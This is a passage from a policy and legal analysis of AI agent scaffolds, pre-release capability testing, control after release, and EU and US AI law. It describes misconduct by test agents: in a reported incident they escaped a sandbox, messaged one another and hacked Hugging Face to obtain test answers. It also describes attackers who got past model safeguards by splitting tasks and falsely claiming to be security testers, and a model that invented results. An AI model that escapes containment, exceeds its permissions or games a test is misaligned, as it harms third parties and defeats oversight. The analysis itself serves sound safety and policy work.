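Chance adds more uncertainty. If the test had 100 independent tasks, a score of 35% would have a 95% margin of error of about nine percentage points, so the developer could not confidently say whether the model's true success rate was above or below an alert level of 38.5%.

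Developers have set margins in other units. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes buffers measured in months or in effective computing power. A developer who knows how fast outside methods improve can convert a buffer in months into a factor. If those methods doubled scores every year, six months between tests would require a factor of about 1.41 and an alert level of 35.4%, so the measured 35% would fall just short of triggering an alert.

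An alert could require several more weeks of elicitation, perhaps by a different team, instead of blocking the release. This would suit a score of 35%, because the alert level is above 35% for some plausible values of *g* and below it for others.

### What outside evaluators can add

An outside evaluator may have scaffolds and expertise that the developer lacks, and it has less reason to want a low score. But Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators typically have days rather than weeks to test a model. AISI and Apollo Research, a safety lab, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas METR hoped a month would be enough for its procedure.

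Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels of access to the model. With black-box access, evaluators send prompts and read the outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds limited information from inside the model, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. White-box access lets evaluators examine all its internal workings and train it further. Evaluators also need to know what the developer has already tried, so they can look for gaps instead of repeating its tests.

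Deeper access makes evaluators less likely to miss a dangerous ability, but it creates security risks, because an evaluator could leak trade secrets or misuse a version of the model without refusals. The developer's staff also have to spend time supervising the work. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these problems with controlled interfaces, confidentiality agreements and practices from other industries. The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means.

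Outside testing of Astra improved on earlier practice but was incomplete. Bowen and colleagues found in 2025 that outside evaluators mostly tested models with their safeguards on. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, received a helpful-only version of Astra and tested it with OpenAI's production filters off. AISI, however, had too little time for some of its work and could not complete its tests of whether Astra evades monitoring while acting as an agent.

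Outside evaluators sometimes find less capability than the developer does. In Irregular's tests, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware but did not successfully attack a fully hardened target. OpenAI's own team reported successful attacks on a hardened browser and operating system. The targets and conditions differed, so the scaffold may not explain the different results, but a negative outside test should not override a developer's own evidence of a dangerous capability.

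The main objection is that no evaluator can match thousands of users. Suppose each attempt to build a better scaffold has a 1% chance of a major improvement, and the attempts are independent. An evaluator that makes 20 attempts has about an 18% chance of finding at least one. A thousand outside builders, making one attempt each, are almost certain to find one. Real builders copy one another, so their attempts are not independent, which makes the difference smaller but still large.

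This is a good reason not to treat an outside evaluation as proof of safety. The evaluation is still useful because many users will adopt existing scaffolds, which an evaluator can test before release. A second team's improvement over the developer's score would also help estimate *g*.

### What was foreseeable

Saying that a developer "should have foreseen" the harm can mean that it should have expected someone to build a better scaffold, that it should have known roughly how much the scaffold would add, or that it should have predicted the harm that followed. The evidence for these is not equally strong. (Courts have their own tests of foreseeability, which may give different answers.)

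A developer can be nearly certain that someone will build a better scaffold for a widely available model. METR assumes this in its guidelines, and OpenAI acknowledges in its system card that different scaffolding could bring out more capability. The developer in the running example could not have known which firm would build one or when, but it should have expected that some firm would.

The size of the gain is much harder to predict. The evidence supports a range, which depends on how the developer tested the model. A developer that used a strong scaffold suited to the task could reasonably expect a modest gain but could not rule out a large one. A developer that used a plain scaffold should have allowed for at least a doubling, since published comparisons include factors of three and four. The developer in the example should therefore have considered a factor of 2.3 possible, even if it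 could not have predicted the 80%.

Developers can often foresee the type of harm, because they choose their tests with particular harms in mind. OpenAI's threat scenarios for Astra include a self-spreading attack on widely used software, disruption of critical infrastructure and a major intrusion into the financial system. A developer that measures cyberattack skill can foresee that a customer might use the model to break into a company's computers and destroy data. The developer can't predict who the victim will be or whether the customer will cause this harm deliberately or through carelessness, both of which the customer is much better placed to know.

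## Who has control after release

In the running example, the developer had already released the model when the new scaffold appeared. The developer's remaining control depended mostly on whether it hosted the model or had published the weights. The scaffold builder and the customer also had some control, each over a different part of the system.

| Party | What it can see | What it can change or stop |
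|---|---|---|
| Developer, hosted access | Prompts, outputs, account details, volume of use | Filters, identity checks, rate limits, accounts, the model itself |
| Developer, open weights | Nothing, unless someone reports it | Only its future models |
| Scaffold builder | Its own code and tests, plus users' activity if the scaffold sends back logs | Design, default settings, permissions, logging |
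| Deployer | The purpose, the targets and the results | Targets, passwords and keys, human supervision, when to end the run |

### What a host can and can't see

With hosted access, the scaffold usually runs outside the developer's servers. The developer receives the text that the scaffold sends, which may include its standing instructions and a list of tools, but not the code that determines what to send next. The developer also can't see what the scaffold sends to other companies' models. A scaffold can therefore split an attack into small tasks that each look like ordinary technical work.

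A filter can still detect an attack that is split into many harmless-looking requests. If it flags 1% of such requests and the flags are independent, an attack that needs 200 requests has an 87% chance of being flagged at least once. But a security firm testing a client's network with permission would send much the same requests and be flagged about as often. To tell the two apart, the developer needs to know who the customer is and whether the network's owner agreed to the test, and a prompt is poor evidence of either.

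A developer could block most outside scaffolds by offering the model only inside its own product, at least for the first weeks after release. That would also shut out every business that wants to build on the model. Some outside scaffolds would still work, because an outside program can operate the developer's product as part of a larger scaffold.

With open weights, the developer has none of these controls. If a user rents access to a copy of the model from a hosting company, that company can monitor requests and close accounts much as a developer would. But a user who loses an account can switch to another host or run the model on their own machines.

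### Contracts and vetted access

A usage policy lists what customers may not do with a model. It gives the developer grounds to close an account, but the developer still has to discover the misuse. Anthropic studied 832 of the accounts it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, choosing those it had enough detail about to classify the users' methods. Between them, these users had applied AI to every stage of an attack, from scouting a target to causing damage.

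When a company buys access to a model and sells a product built on it, the person using the product may have no agreement with the developer. The developer can require the company to pass on its restrictions, check its own customers and report abuse, and can end the contract if it doubts the company will do so, as OpenAI decided to do with Cursor. With a volunteer's free scaffold, each user typically connects their own account. The developer then has a contract with the user but not with the scaffold builder, so it can't require the builder to add logging or remove a dangerous tool.

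Contracts can also include an indemnity, a promise to cover another party's losses. This shifts the cost of an attack but doesn't make anyone better able to stop it. If the customer in the running example had indemnified the developer, and the harmed company successfully sued the developer, the developer could try to recover the money from the customer. The harmed company could still sue either of them, because it didn't sign the contract. An indemnity is worth only what the party giving it can pay, so one from a criminal using a false name is probably worth nothing.

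Vetted-access programmes do affect what people can do with the model. A developer checks who a customer is and then relaxes some of the model's restrictions for that customer, as OpenAI does under Daybreak Blue. After the July incident, OpenAI added Hugging Face to another programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, so that Hugging Face could use the models to improve its defenses (OpenAI, 2026).

The approved customer takes over much of the control that the filters had provided. It has to decide which employees may use the account, which networks they may test and how to keep the login details safe. A developer could make such precautions a condition of access. In August, while preparing Astra for outside testing, OpenAI said it would give its testing partners "recommended security controls" for the riskier work, which is weaker than requiring them.

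### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its models to break into organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

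The attackers had written their own scaffold around Claude Code, a scaffold made by Anthropic. The attackers' scaffold divided each attack into small jobs, gave them to several copies of Claude, tracked progress and collected the results. Most of the hacking tools were standard open-source ones, and the custom work went into connecting them to the model. The attackers told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defenses. Claude was given individual jobs that seemed reasonable, without the plan that connected them.

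Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scouting to a break-in. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. Anthropic inferred the overall share from the speed, volume and pattern of requests. It could see only what happened through Claude, so it may have missed work that people did elsewhere, in which case Claude's true share would be lower. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them. For example, it reported passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results.

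The group's sustained activity eventually exposed it. Anthropic spent the next ten days determining the extent of the operation, banning accounts as it found them, notifying affected organisations and working with the authorities. It later improved its filters for cyberattacks and began developing ways to detect them earlier. Banning the accounts ended the attackers' access to the model, but it could not remove them from networks they had already entered, and there was evidence that they had handed access to those networks to other teams.

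The attackers could have stopped at any approval step, but they wanted the attack to succeed. Among the other parties, Anthropic had the best opportunities to prevent it. Before the campaign began, a proper identity check might have exposed the attackers' claim to work for a security firm. Anthropic could also have intervened during the scouting, before any break-in, if its monitoring had connected the separate jobs. The makers of the open-source hacking tools had no comparable view of what was happening. If the model's weights had been open, Anthropic would have had neither opportunity and might never have learned of the campaign.

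Anthropic had expected AI to become more useful to hackers, but was struck by how quickly this happened at scale. This is some evidence that even a developer with good information about its model can predict the kind of misuse better than when it will happen.

### ARTEX

The espionage group kept its scaffold private, but ARTEX was public from the start. It is a scaffold for penetration testing, which means attacking a network with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses. According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), a programmer known as Autumn-27 published it in July 2026 and said it was for authorised tests within a defined scope. ARTEX has no model of its own. The user connects one and sets a goal, and ARTEX runs a team of specialised agents to pursue it.

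Criminals and state-backed groups were using it by August. In one campaign against South Korean financial institutions, attackers took personal information about some 67,000 people. The FBI found that in some intrusions, attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours, and that people with very little technical skill could run several complex attacks at once.

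On 8 October Autumn-27 took the code down. In a statement quoted in *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’* (Cox, 2026), the programmer denied any connection with the attacks, called malicious use "entirely counter to my original intent" and said that ARTEX would become closed-source. But other people had copies, and Cox spoke to several who were offering them to anyone. The FBI also found modified versions and a commercial edition called ARTEX PRO.

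The attacks continued after the withdrawal. Two weeks later, on 22 October, the European Commission detected the first signs of one. It confirmed that the attackers had used a publicly available AI tool. According to a POLITICO report cited in *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (Martin, 2026), the EU's cybersecurity team had identified the tool as ARTEX. The attack reportedly disrupted payroll, leave requests and other staff services for more than ten days.

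Withdrawing the ARTEX code appears to have achieved little. ThreatRoundup (2026) reported that of 8,427 ARTEX control panels found on the internet between June and late November, 7,596 (90%) first appeared after the code was taken down. Some belong to researchers and legitimate testers, so this isn't a count of attackers, but ARTEX clearly kept spreading. A scaffold builder can't recall published code, much as a developer can't recall published weights.

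Autumn-27 had far more control before publishing ARTEX, and could have offered it as an online service, checked who was using it, kept logs and required proof that users were allowed to test their targets. Restrictions inside downloadable code are weaker because the user can delete them. Restrictions that exist only as instructions to the model are weaker still because the model may not follow them. Shaket (2026), in *Agent harness engineering*, an article for Red Hat's software developers, argues for enforcing permissions and sandboxing in the infrastructure around the model. This protects a deployer from its own agent's mistakes, but a deployer who controls the infrastructure and wants to attack someone can turn the protection off.

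### Cheap models, stolen keys and resellers

The developers of the models behind ARTEX had varying amounts of control. ARTEX works with Claude and GPT, but the FBI found that attackers mostly used Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family. These are capable and cheap, and the FBI saw no sign of safeguards when a user described the job as penetration testing. Training the models to refuse more of these requests before release might have slowed some attackers, though not those skilled enough to remove the refusals from open weights.

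Hosted models have a different weakness, because thieves can use a customer's account. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (Greig, 2026) reports that Amazon found groups using ARTEX to steal access keys for AI models. A key identifies the account that pays for a request. The groups used stolen keys to run the AI that searched for more keys, so their victims paid for the operation. Even if the developer checked the account owner's identity, someone else is sending the requests. Closing the account stops the thief but also cuts off an honest customer.

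Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned about both kinds of access on 24 November 2026. It had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency's explanation that attack scaffolds were widely available and that attackers combined them with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". A reseller buys or steals access to a hosted model and sells it on, so the developer sees the reseller's account but not the person using the model.

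No single company can keep attackers from combining a scaffold with a model. The NCSC named five attack scaffolds besides ARTEX and said that tools of this kind come and go. Some of the same attackers would probably have used another scaffold if Autumn-27 had never published ARTEX, and they could have connected ARTEX to a different model if one developer had blocked it. Still, each restriction slows attackers down or raises their expenses, and weaker attackers may give up.

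The organisations under attack had the most control over whether the attacks succeeded. According to the NCSC, none of the weaknesses involved were new, and basic security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency, also found that attackers used familiar techniques, though the scaffolds let them work faster and on more targets at once. The scaffolds also generate a lot of network activity, which helps defenders notice them, but an attack that takes three hours leaves little time to respond. People whose data is stolen from a bank have no say in how well the bank protects it.

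These findings also show a limit of the capability tests that developers run before release. ARTEX did its damage largely by making ordinary attacks cheap enough to run against many organisations. A benchmark score measures how many tasks a system can complete, so it might not change even if each attack cost a tenth as much.

### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI was the developer, the scaffold builder and the deployer. It was testing several models, led by one intended only for internal research, on a difficult hacking test called ExploitGym. To measure the models' full capability, it had reduced their refusals and switched off the filters that protect its public products. The models ran in a sandbox without direct internet access. They escaped through an unknown flaw in software that the sandbox used to install packages, then attacked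 Hugging Face, without any person telling them to, to look for the test's answers.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) identifies several points at which the company could have acted sooner:

| Date | What happened | What OpenAI could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent leaving messages for others and reaching the internet without permission | Passed the warning to the people able to stop the runs |
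| 5–8 July | Security staff repaired the affected software, and the tests resumed | Kept the tests paused until it understood the agents' behaviour |
| 8–13 July | The agents got out again and broke into Hugging Face | Run its usual monitoring of the models' written reasoning |
| 19 July | An alert led OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests | By then, only limited the damage |

The lack of monitoring is the hardest of these to excuse. Unlike refusals, a monitor that reads the model's reasoning and alerts a person doesn't hide what the model can do, so OpenAI could have left it on without distorting the measurement. OpenAI later estimated that its current monitoring system would have caught the early activity and alerted security staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

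The choice of tasks also played a part. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. The agents rarely gave up, even when a task looked impossible, and some tried increasingly risky methods. Giving them an acceptable way to stop might have prevented much of the trouble. OpenAI has since begun training its models to stop safely or ask for help when a task seems broken.

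Hugging Face controlled only its own systems. The agents used previously unknown flaws in its software and login details that its users had exposed publicly. Its security team detected and stopped the intrusion, and disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own models. To help with the response, Hugging Face ran a Chinese model on its own machines, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026). Because the model was open, Hugging Face could use it without asking the developer, though the same openness lets attackers use a model unobserved.

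One company held all three roles, so it had no outside scaffold builder or customer to blame. Yet even within that company, the leaders who handled the security incident on 5 July did not know about the agents' messages, though another team had seen some of them in May. Separate companies would have found it even harder to share such a warning because of contracts and trade secrets.

OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever it gives tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol during training or testing. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A developer can impose rules like these on its own staff at once. It would have to negotiate them with a customer who builds a separate scaffold, and it has no way to impose them on someone who has downloaded the weights.

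## Duties under AI statutes

Legislatures can impose rules on people who download a model, which the model's developer can't do. But the AI laws that the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed place most duties to test for dangerous capabilities on the company that trained the model. The EU's AI Act covers some scaffold builders, mainly when the finished system does a job the Act lists as high-risk, and hacking is not on that list. The state laws cover a scaffold builder only if it also trains very large models.

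| Law | Who has the main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | The model's developer | Applies since August 2025; the Commission can enforce it since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The system's provider and deployer | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | In force since January 2026 |
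| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Takes effect in January 2027, with audits from 2028 |

### What the EU requires of the model's developer

The AI Act has separate rules for models and for systems. Both put the main duties on the "provider", which for a model is normally its developer. The strictest model rules cover general-purpose models with "systemic risk", whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

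Under the text in activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, the developer of such a model must evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. The developer must also assess and mitigate systemic risks from its development, release or use. Running a model in someone else's scaffold is a use of the model, so this duty covers the resulting risks. The developer must also report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Since August 2026, as Riegler and colleagues note, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself and restrict its availability.

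Article 55 doesn't specify what scaffold to test with. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can choose to sign, contains more detailed rules. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, developers may rely on an approved code to demonstrate compliance, but the code grants no presumption of conformity. A developer could therefore sign the Code and still face a finding that its tests were inadequate. The amendment contradicts *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), which describes the Code as creating a presumption that a developer who follows it complies with the Act.

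Under the Code, every signatory with a systemic-risk model must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the tests must bring out what the model can do in practice, including as part of a larger system with tools or a scaffold. Under the Code's appendix on testing, developers should also match the elicitation skills of the attackers they are worried about and the scaffolds they expect people to use.

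Signatories must also leave a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable, to allow for uncertainty, later gains in capability, and weaknesses in the tests and safeguards. The Code doesn't set the size of the margin. A developer that measured 35% against a threshold of 50% would have to explain why a margin of 15 percentage points was enough, which would be difficult if it had tested the model only in a basic scaffold.

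After release, signatories must keep monitoring the model through sources such as incident reports and user feedback. If the risk becomes unacceptable, or foreseeably will, they must restrict or withhold the model, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. They must also update their safety report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined their case for accepting the risk. The Code's examples include a material change in how people use the model or build it into AI systems. This example covers a third-party scaffold more clearly than OpenAI's framework does, because the framework refers to integrations into OpenAI's systems.

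### The one-third rule for modified models

A scaffold builder would take on a model provider's duties if its work counted as making a new model. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the EU AI Act doesn't settle who is responsible after someone modifies a general-purpose model. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than about a third of the computing power used to train the original. The Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that this will happen only in exceptional cases.

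For a model trained with 10^25 operations, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10^24. A scaffold uses no training compute, so its builder can't reach the threshold however much the scaffold adds to the model's abilities. Counting the compute used to design the scaffold would make little difference. AgentFlow's search ran on 192 processors for seven days. If each performed 10^15 operations per second, roughly the peak speed of a high-end AI chip, the total would be about 1.2 × 10^23 operations, less than 4% of the threshold.

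The rule is practical because a company can estimate its compute before it starts work, and a small firm that adapts a model for its customers avoids a frontier developer's paperwork. But compute is a poor measure of added danger. Even a few training examples can bring out an ability that a model already has, and such training would also fall far below the one-third threshold.

### System providers, deployers and Article 25

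*Article 3* on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists six kinds of operator: provider, product manufacturer, deployer, authorised representative, importer and distributor. A provider develops a system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. Both have extensive duties if the system is high-risk, and few otherwise.

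Under the EU AI Act, a system is high-risk if it is one of certain regulated products or a safety component of one, or if its intended use is in one of eight listed areas, including employment, education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The EU AI Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). It postponed the main high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed areas, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

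The postponement includes Article 25, which deals with companies that change or supply parts of someone else's system. Under the European Commission's *Article 25* text, a third party will become the provider of a high-risk system if it does one of the following:

- puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market
- substantially modifies such a system, and the system remains high-risk
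- changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk.

The original provider then no longer counts as the provider of the changed system, but it must give the new provider technical documentation, information about known failures, and access for testing. It can avoid these duties by clearly stating in advance that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from CERRE, a think tank on European regulation, gives an example of the third route. A company licenses a general-purpose chat system and builds a recruiting tool on it. The tool sends the model a job description and a batch of CVs with a prepared prompt, then returns a ranked shortlist. This tool is a simple scaffold, and because recruitment is on the high-risk list, the company becomes the provider of the whole system.

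The second route could also cover scaffolds. CERRE suggests that the Commission's guidelines should list agent scaffolding, added tools and revised standing instructions as possible substantial modifications. However, that test compares a changed system with the version that passed a conformity assessment, the formal check for high-risk systems. A general-purpose system usually hasn't had one, so there is nothing to compare it with. CERRE also thinks Article 25 is a poor fit for an agent that drifts into a high-risk activity by itself, since nobody decided to change its purpose.

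General-purpose agents may count as high-risk by default. Gardhouse and colleagues report that under draft guidelines from May 2026, a general-purpose system is high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer in the terms of service won't be enough if the other materials suggest that such uses are feasible.

The fourth paragraph of Article 25 comes closest to naming scaffold builders. It requires anyone who supplies a model, tool, service or component for a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's provider on the information, technical access and other help they will give. A firm that sells a scaffold for use in a recruiting system would need such an agreement, but a volunteer who publishes a scaffold under an open-source licence would be exempt. The exemption doesn't cover general-purpose models,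 so a model's developer would still have the duty after publishing the weights.

### Whether the Act leaves out the scaffold builder

Riegler and colleagues argue that none of the Act's roles clearly fits a person who assembles a scaffold. They anticipate the objection that this person is already a provider, and give three reasons to doubt it.

Under the EU AI Act, a provider's duties begin only when it places a system on the market or puts it into service. A scaffold built to measure a model's capability may never be used outside the organization that built it. But a system can be put into service without being sold. The definition, quoted by the Austrian regulator RTR, includes supply "for own use in the Union for its intended purpose", so a firm that connects a model to its own scaffold and uses the result in its business has probably put a system into service. Evaluators have a stronger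 case that these duties don't apply to them, because the Act exempts research and testing before release. CERRE notes that this exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions.

Their second reason is that the rule on substantial modification applies only to a high-risk system already on the market, and an open-weights model may not qualify. That is correct, but the change-of-purpose rule applies to systems that are not already high-risk, so it can cover the recruiting tool. A builder who starts with a bare model may count as a provider without Article 25, because it can be the original provider of a new system. None of this makes a hacking scaffold high-risk, though, so Riegler and colleagues are right about the case that concerns them most.

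The third reason is the most persuasive. The model's developer must test for systemic risks, while companies that build on the model face light rules that mostly concern information. A firm that sells a hacking scaffold with a model inside is the provider of an AI system under the Act. But if that system is not high-risk, the firm has few duties beyond avoiding prohibited practices and meeting transparency rules, such as telling people that they are dealing with an AI.

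A builder who publishes only the scaffold is harder to classify under the EU AI Act. Under the European Commission's *Article 3* definition, an AI system infers from its input how to generate outputs, which a scaffold can't do without a model. The user who connects the two may therefore be the one who puts the system into service. In that case, an ARTEX user in the EU could be both the provider and the deployer of the system, while Autumn-27, who wrote the code, would be neither. The Act also exempts open-source AI systems unless they are high-risk or fall under the rules on prohibited practices or transparency.

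Another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, will cover many firms that sell scaffolds. Most of its duties begin in December 2027. A manufacturer must take care over every component it builds into a software product, including open-source ones, and is responsible for the security of the whole product. Riegler and colleagues cite this as evidence that European law already ties duties to control. However, the law is meant to protect products from attack, so a scaffold could meet its requirements and still be very good at attacking other people's systems.

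Gardhouse and colleagues point out that somebody has to keep assessing an agent's risks after release, because the model's developer can't foresee them all. The Act will give that job to the system's provider for high-risk uses, but it relies on the model's developer to assess hacking risks, and the developer may not know that the scaffold exists.

### California

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the first frontier AI safety legislation in the United States. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) gives the statute's definition of a frontier developer as someone who has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations. That threshold is ten times the EU's, and the operations counted include the developer's later fine-tuning. A large frontier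 developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it sets capability thresholds, tests for them, applies safeguards and uses outside evaluators. With each new or substantially modified model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from large frontier developers.

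A large developer must also comply with its own framework. If the framework includes a promise to test with the best available scaffold, breaking that promise violates state law. This gives companies a reason to make their frameworks vague. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises to use the best available scaffolds, but the separate document it wrote for its legal obligations doesn't specify any scaffolds.

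The framework has to address "catastrophic risk", which the law defines narrowly. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's handling of the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of three things in that incident:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
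- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The oversight condition could exclude a lot of scaffolded hacking. In the 2025 espionage campaign, people chose the targets and approved the main steps. An attack run that way might not qualify even if it caused a billion dollars in damage.

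SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes harm caused by a frontier model "in combination with other software" if the model "did not materially contribute to the harm". A California State Assembly analysis of the bill gives the same wording. The exclusion doesn't cover harm involving an outside scaffold if the model materially contributed to it. The legislature expected outsiders to build on these models, since the law's definition of "deploy" includes making a model available for combination with other software.

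In the running example, the old model scored 30% in the new scaffold and the new model scored 80%. With a gap that large, the developer would struggle to argue that its model made no material contribution. If the old model had scored 78%, the developer could argue that its new model added only two percentage points to what the customer could already do. The victim's lawyers could reply that the new model still carried out much of the actual attack. SB 53 doesn't define "materially", so it isn't clear which argument would win.

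Another exclusion covers information available in substantially similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer therefore can't claim this exclusion by showing that rival models give the same answer. Anthropic's severity scale for jailbreaks, by contrast, includes what other models can do in its baseline.

SB 1047, a stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, dealt with scaffolds more directly than SB 53, which requires a developer to publish a plan and follow it. A California State Assembly analysis of a draft of SB 1047 shows that its definition of "post-training modification" included giving a model access to tools and combining it with other software. The final bill would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent unreasonable risks of critical harm, including from copies of the model that others had combined with software. It had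 a similar exclusion, but it depended on whether the model had materially contributed to the other software's ability to cause the harm.

The California legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. Every year from 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". New definitions could cover more developers, but a firm that only writes scaffolds would probably remain outside the law.

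### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026) that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A first violation can cost up to $1 million.

Under the version that the legislature passed in 2025, harm caused by another person counted as the developer's only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, the other person's conduct was a foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and the developer had a reasonable way to prevent or reduce the harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes this standard as narrower than California's, which has no such qualifiers.

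In the running example, the outcome might depend on the third condition, because a developer that hosts its model could have blocked the customer or filtered the requests, while one that published the weights would have had to act before release. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought it much closer to SB 53, so the earlier rule may no longer protect developers.

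The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor with access to test records could see which scaffold a developer used and how much effort it put into elicitation. Outsiders often can't tell this from a published report. The audits won't cover separate companies that write scaffolds.

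### The running example in Europe and California

Suppose the developer's model is large enough to fall under both the EU's systemic-risk rules and California's SB 53, and the developer has signed the Code. An outside firm sells the new scaffold in the EU and California. A customer uses it to break into a company, which loses data and $20 million.

| | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, before release | Test in realistic scaffolds, leave a margin and mitigate the risk | Follow its published framework and summarise the results |
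| Developer, after the 80% result | Reassess the risk, update its report and restrict the model if necessary | Do what its framework promises and avoid misleading statements |
| Developer, after the break-in | Report it if it is a serious incident | No report required |
| Scaffold builder | No duty to test for hacking or report the score | No duty under SB 53 |
| Customer | Few duties under the AI Act; criminal law applies | No duty under SB 53; criminal law applies |

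In the EU, the developer may have breached its duties before anyone was harmed, because it tested only in a plain scaffold. The 80% result gives the developer strong grounds to reassess the model. If it published the weights, though, it can do little beyond updating its report and warning people. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to property, so the developer may also have to report the break-in after learning of it.

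In California, the developer's legal position depends heavily on its own framework. If the framework allows testing in a plain scaffold, the 35% result was probably enough for release. An outside scaffold doesn't oblige the developer to publish a new report, because the developer hasn't deployed a new or substantially modified model. But if the developer keeps telling the public that the model is below the threshold after learning of the 80% result, it may break the rule against materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were both reasonable and made in good faith.

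The break-in is far below the $1 billion level, so SB 53 doesn't require the developer to report it. The law also lets members of the public report critical safety incidents, but neither this break-in nor a dangerous test score counts as one. These AI statutes therefore don't require the scaffold builder to disclose the 80% score in either place.

The answers change if one company both trains the model and writes the scaffold. In Grok Build, SpaceX has the duty to assess the model if the customer picks a SpaceX model, but Anthropic has that duty if the customer picks Claude. The EU supervisor may also change, because under the Omnibus the AI Office generally supervises systems whose model and software come from the same corporate group, while national authorities supervise most of the rest.

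## Liability for harm in United States law

States can fine a developer under their AI statutes, but the fine doesn't compensate the victim. The company whose network the system broke into has to sue to recover its losses. Suppose, as before, that the break-in happens in California and the company loses data and $20 million. Most of its claims would come from tort law, the rules on when one party must pay for harm to another, which state judges have developed case by case. Many of these rules are old and settled, but how courts will apply them to a model inside someone else's scaffold is much less certain, so the developer's and scaffold builder's liability is harder to predict than the customer's.

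### Suing the customer

The usual claim is negligence, which has four elements:

- **Duty**: the defendant owed the victim reasonable care.
- **Breach**: the defendant did not take that care.
- **Cause**: the breach led to the harm, and the connection was close enough for a court to hold the defendant responsible.
- **Damage**: the victim suffered a loss of a kind that courts compensate.

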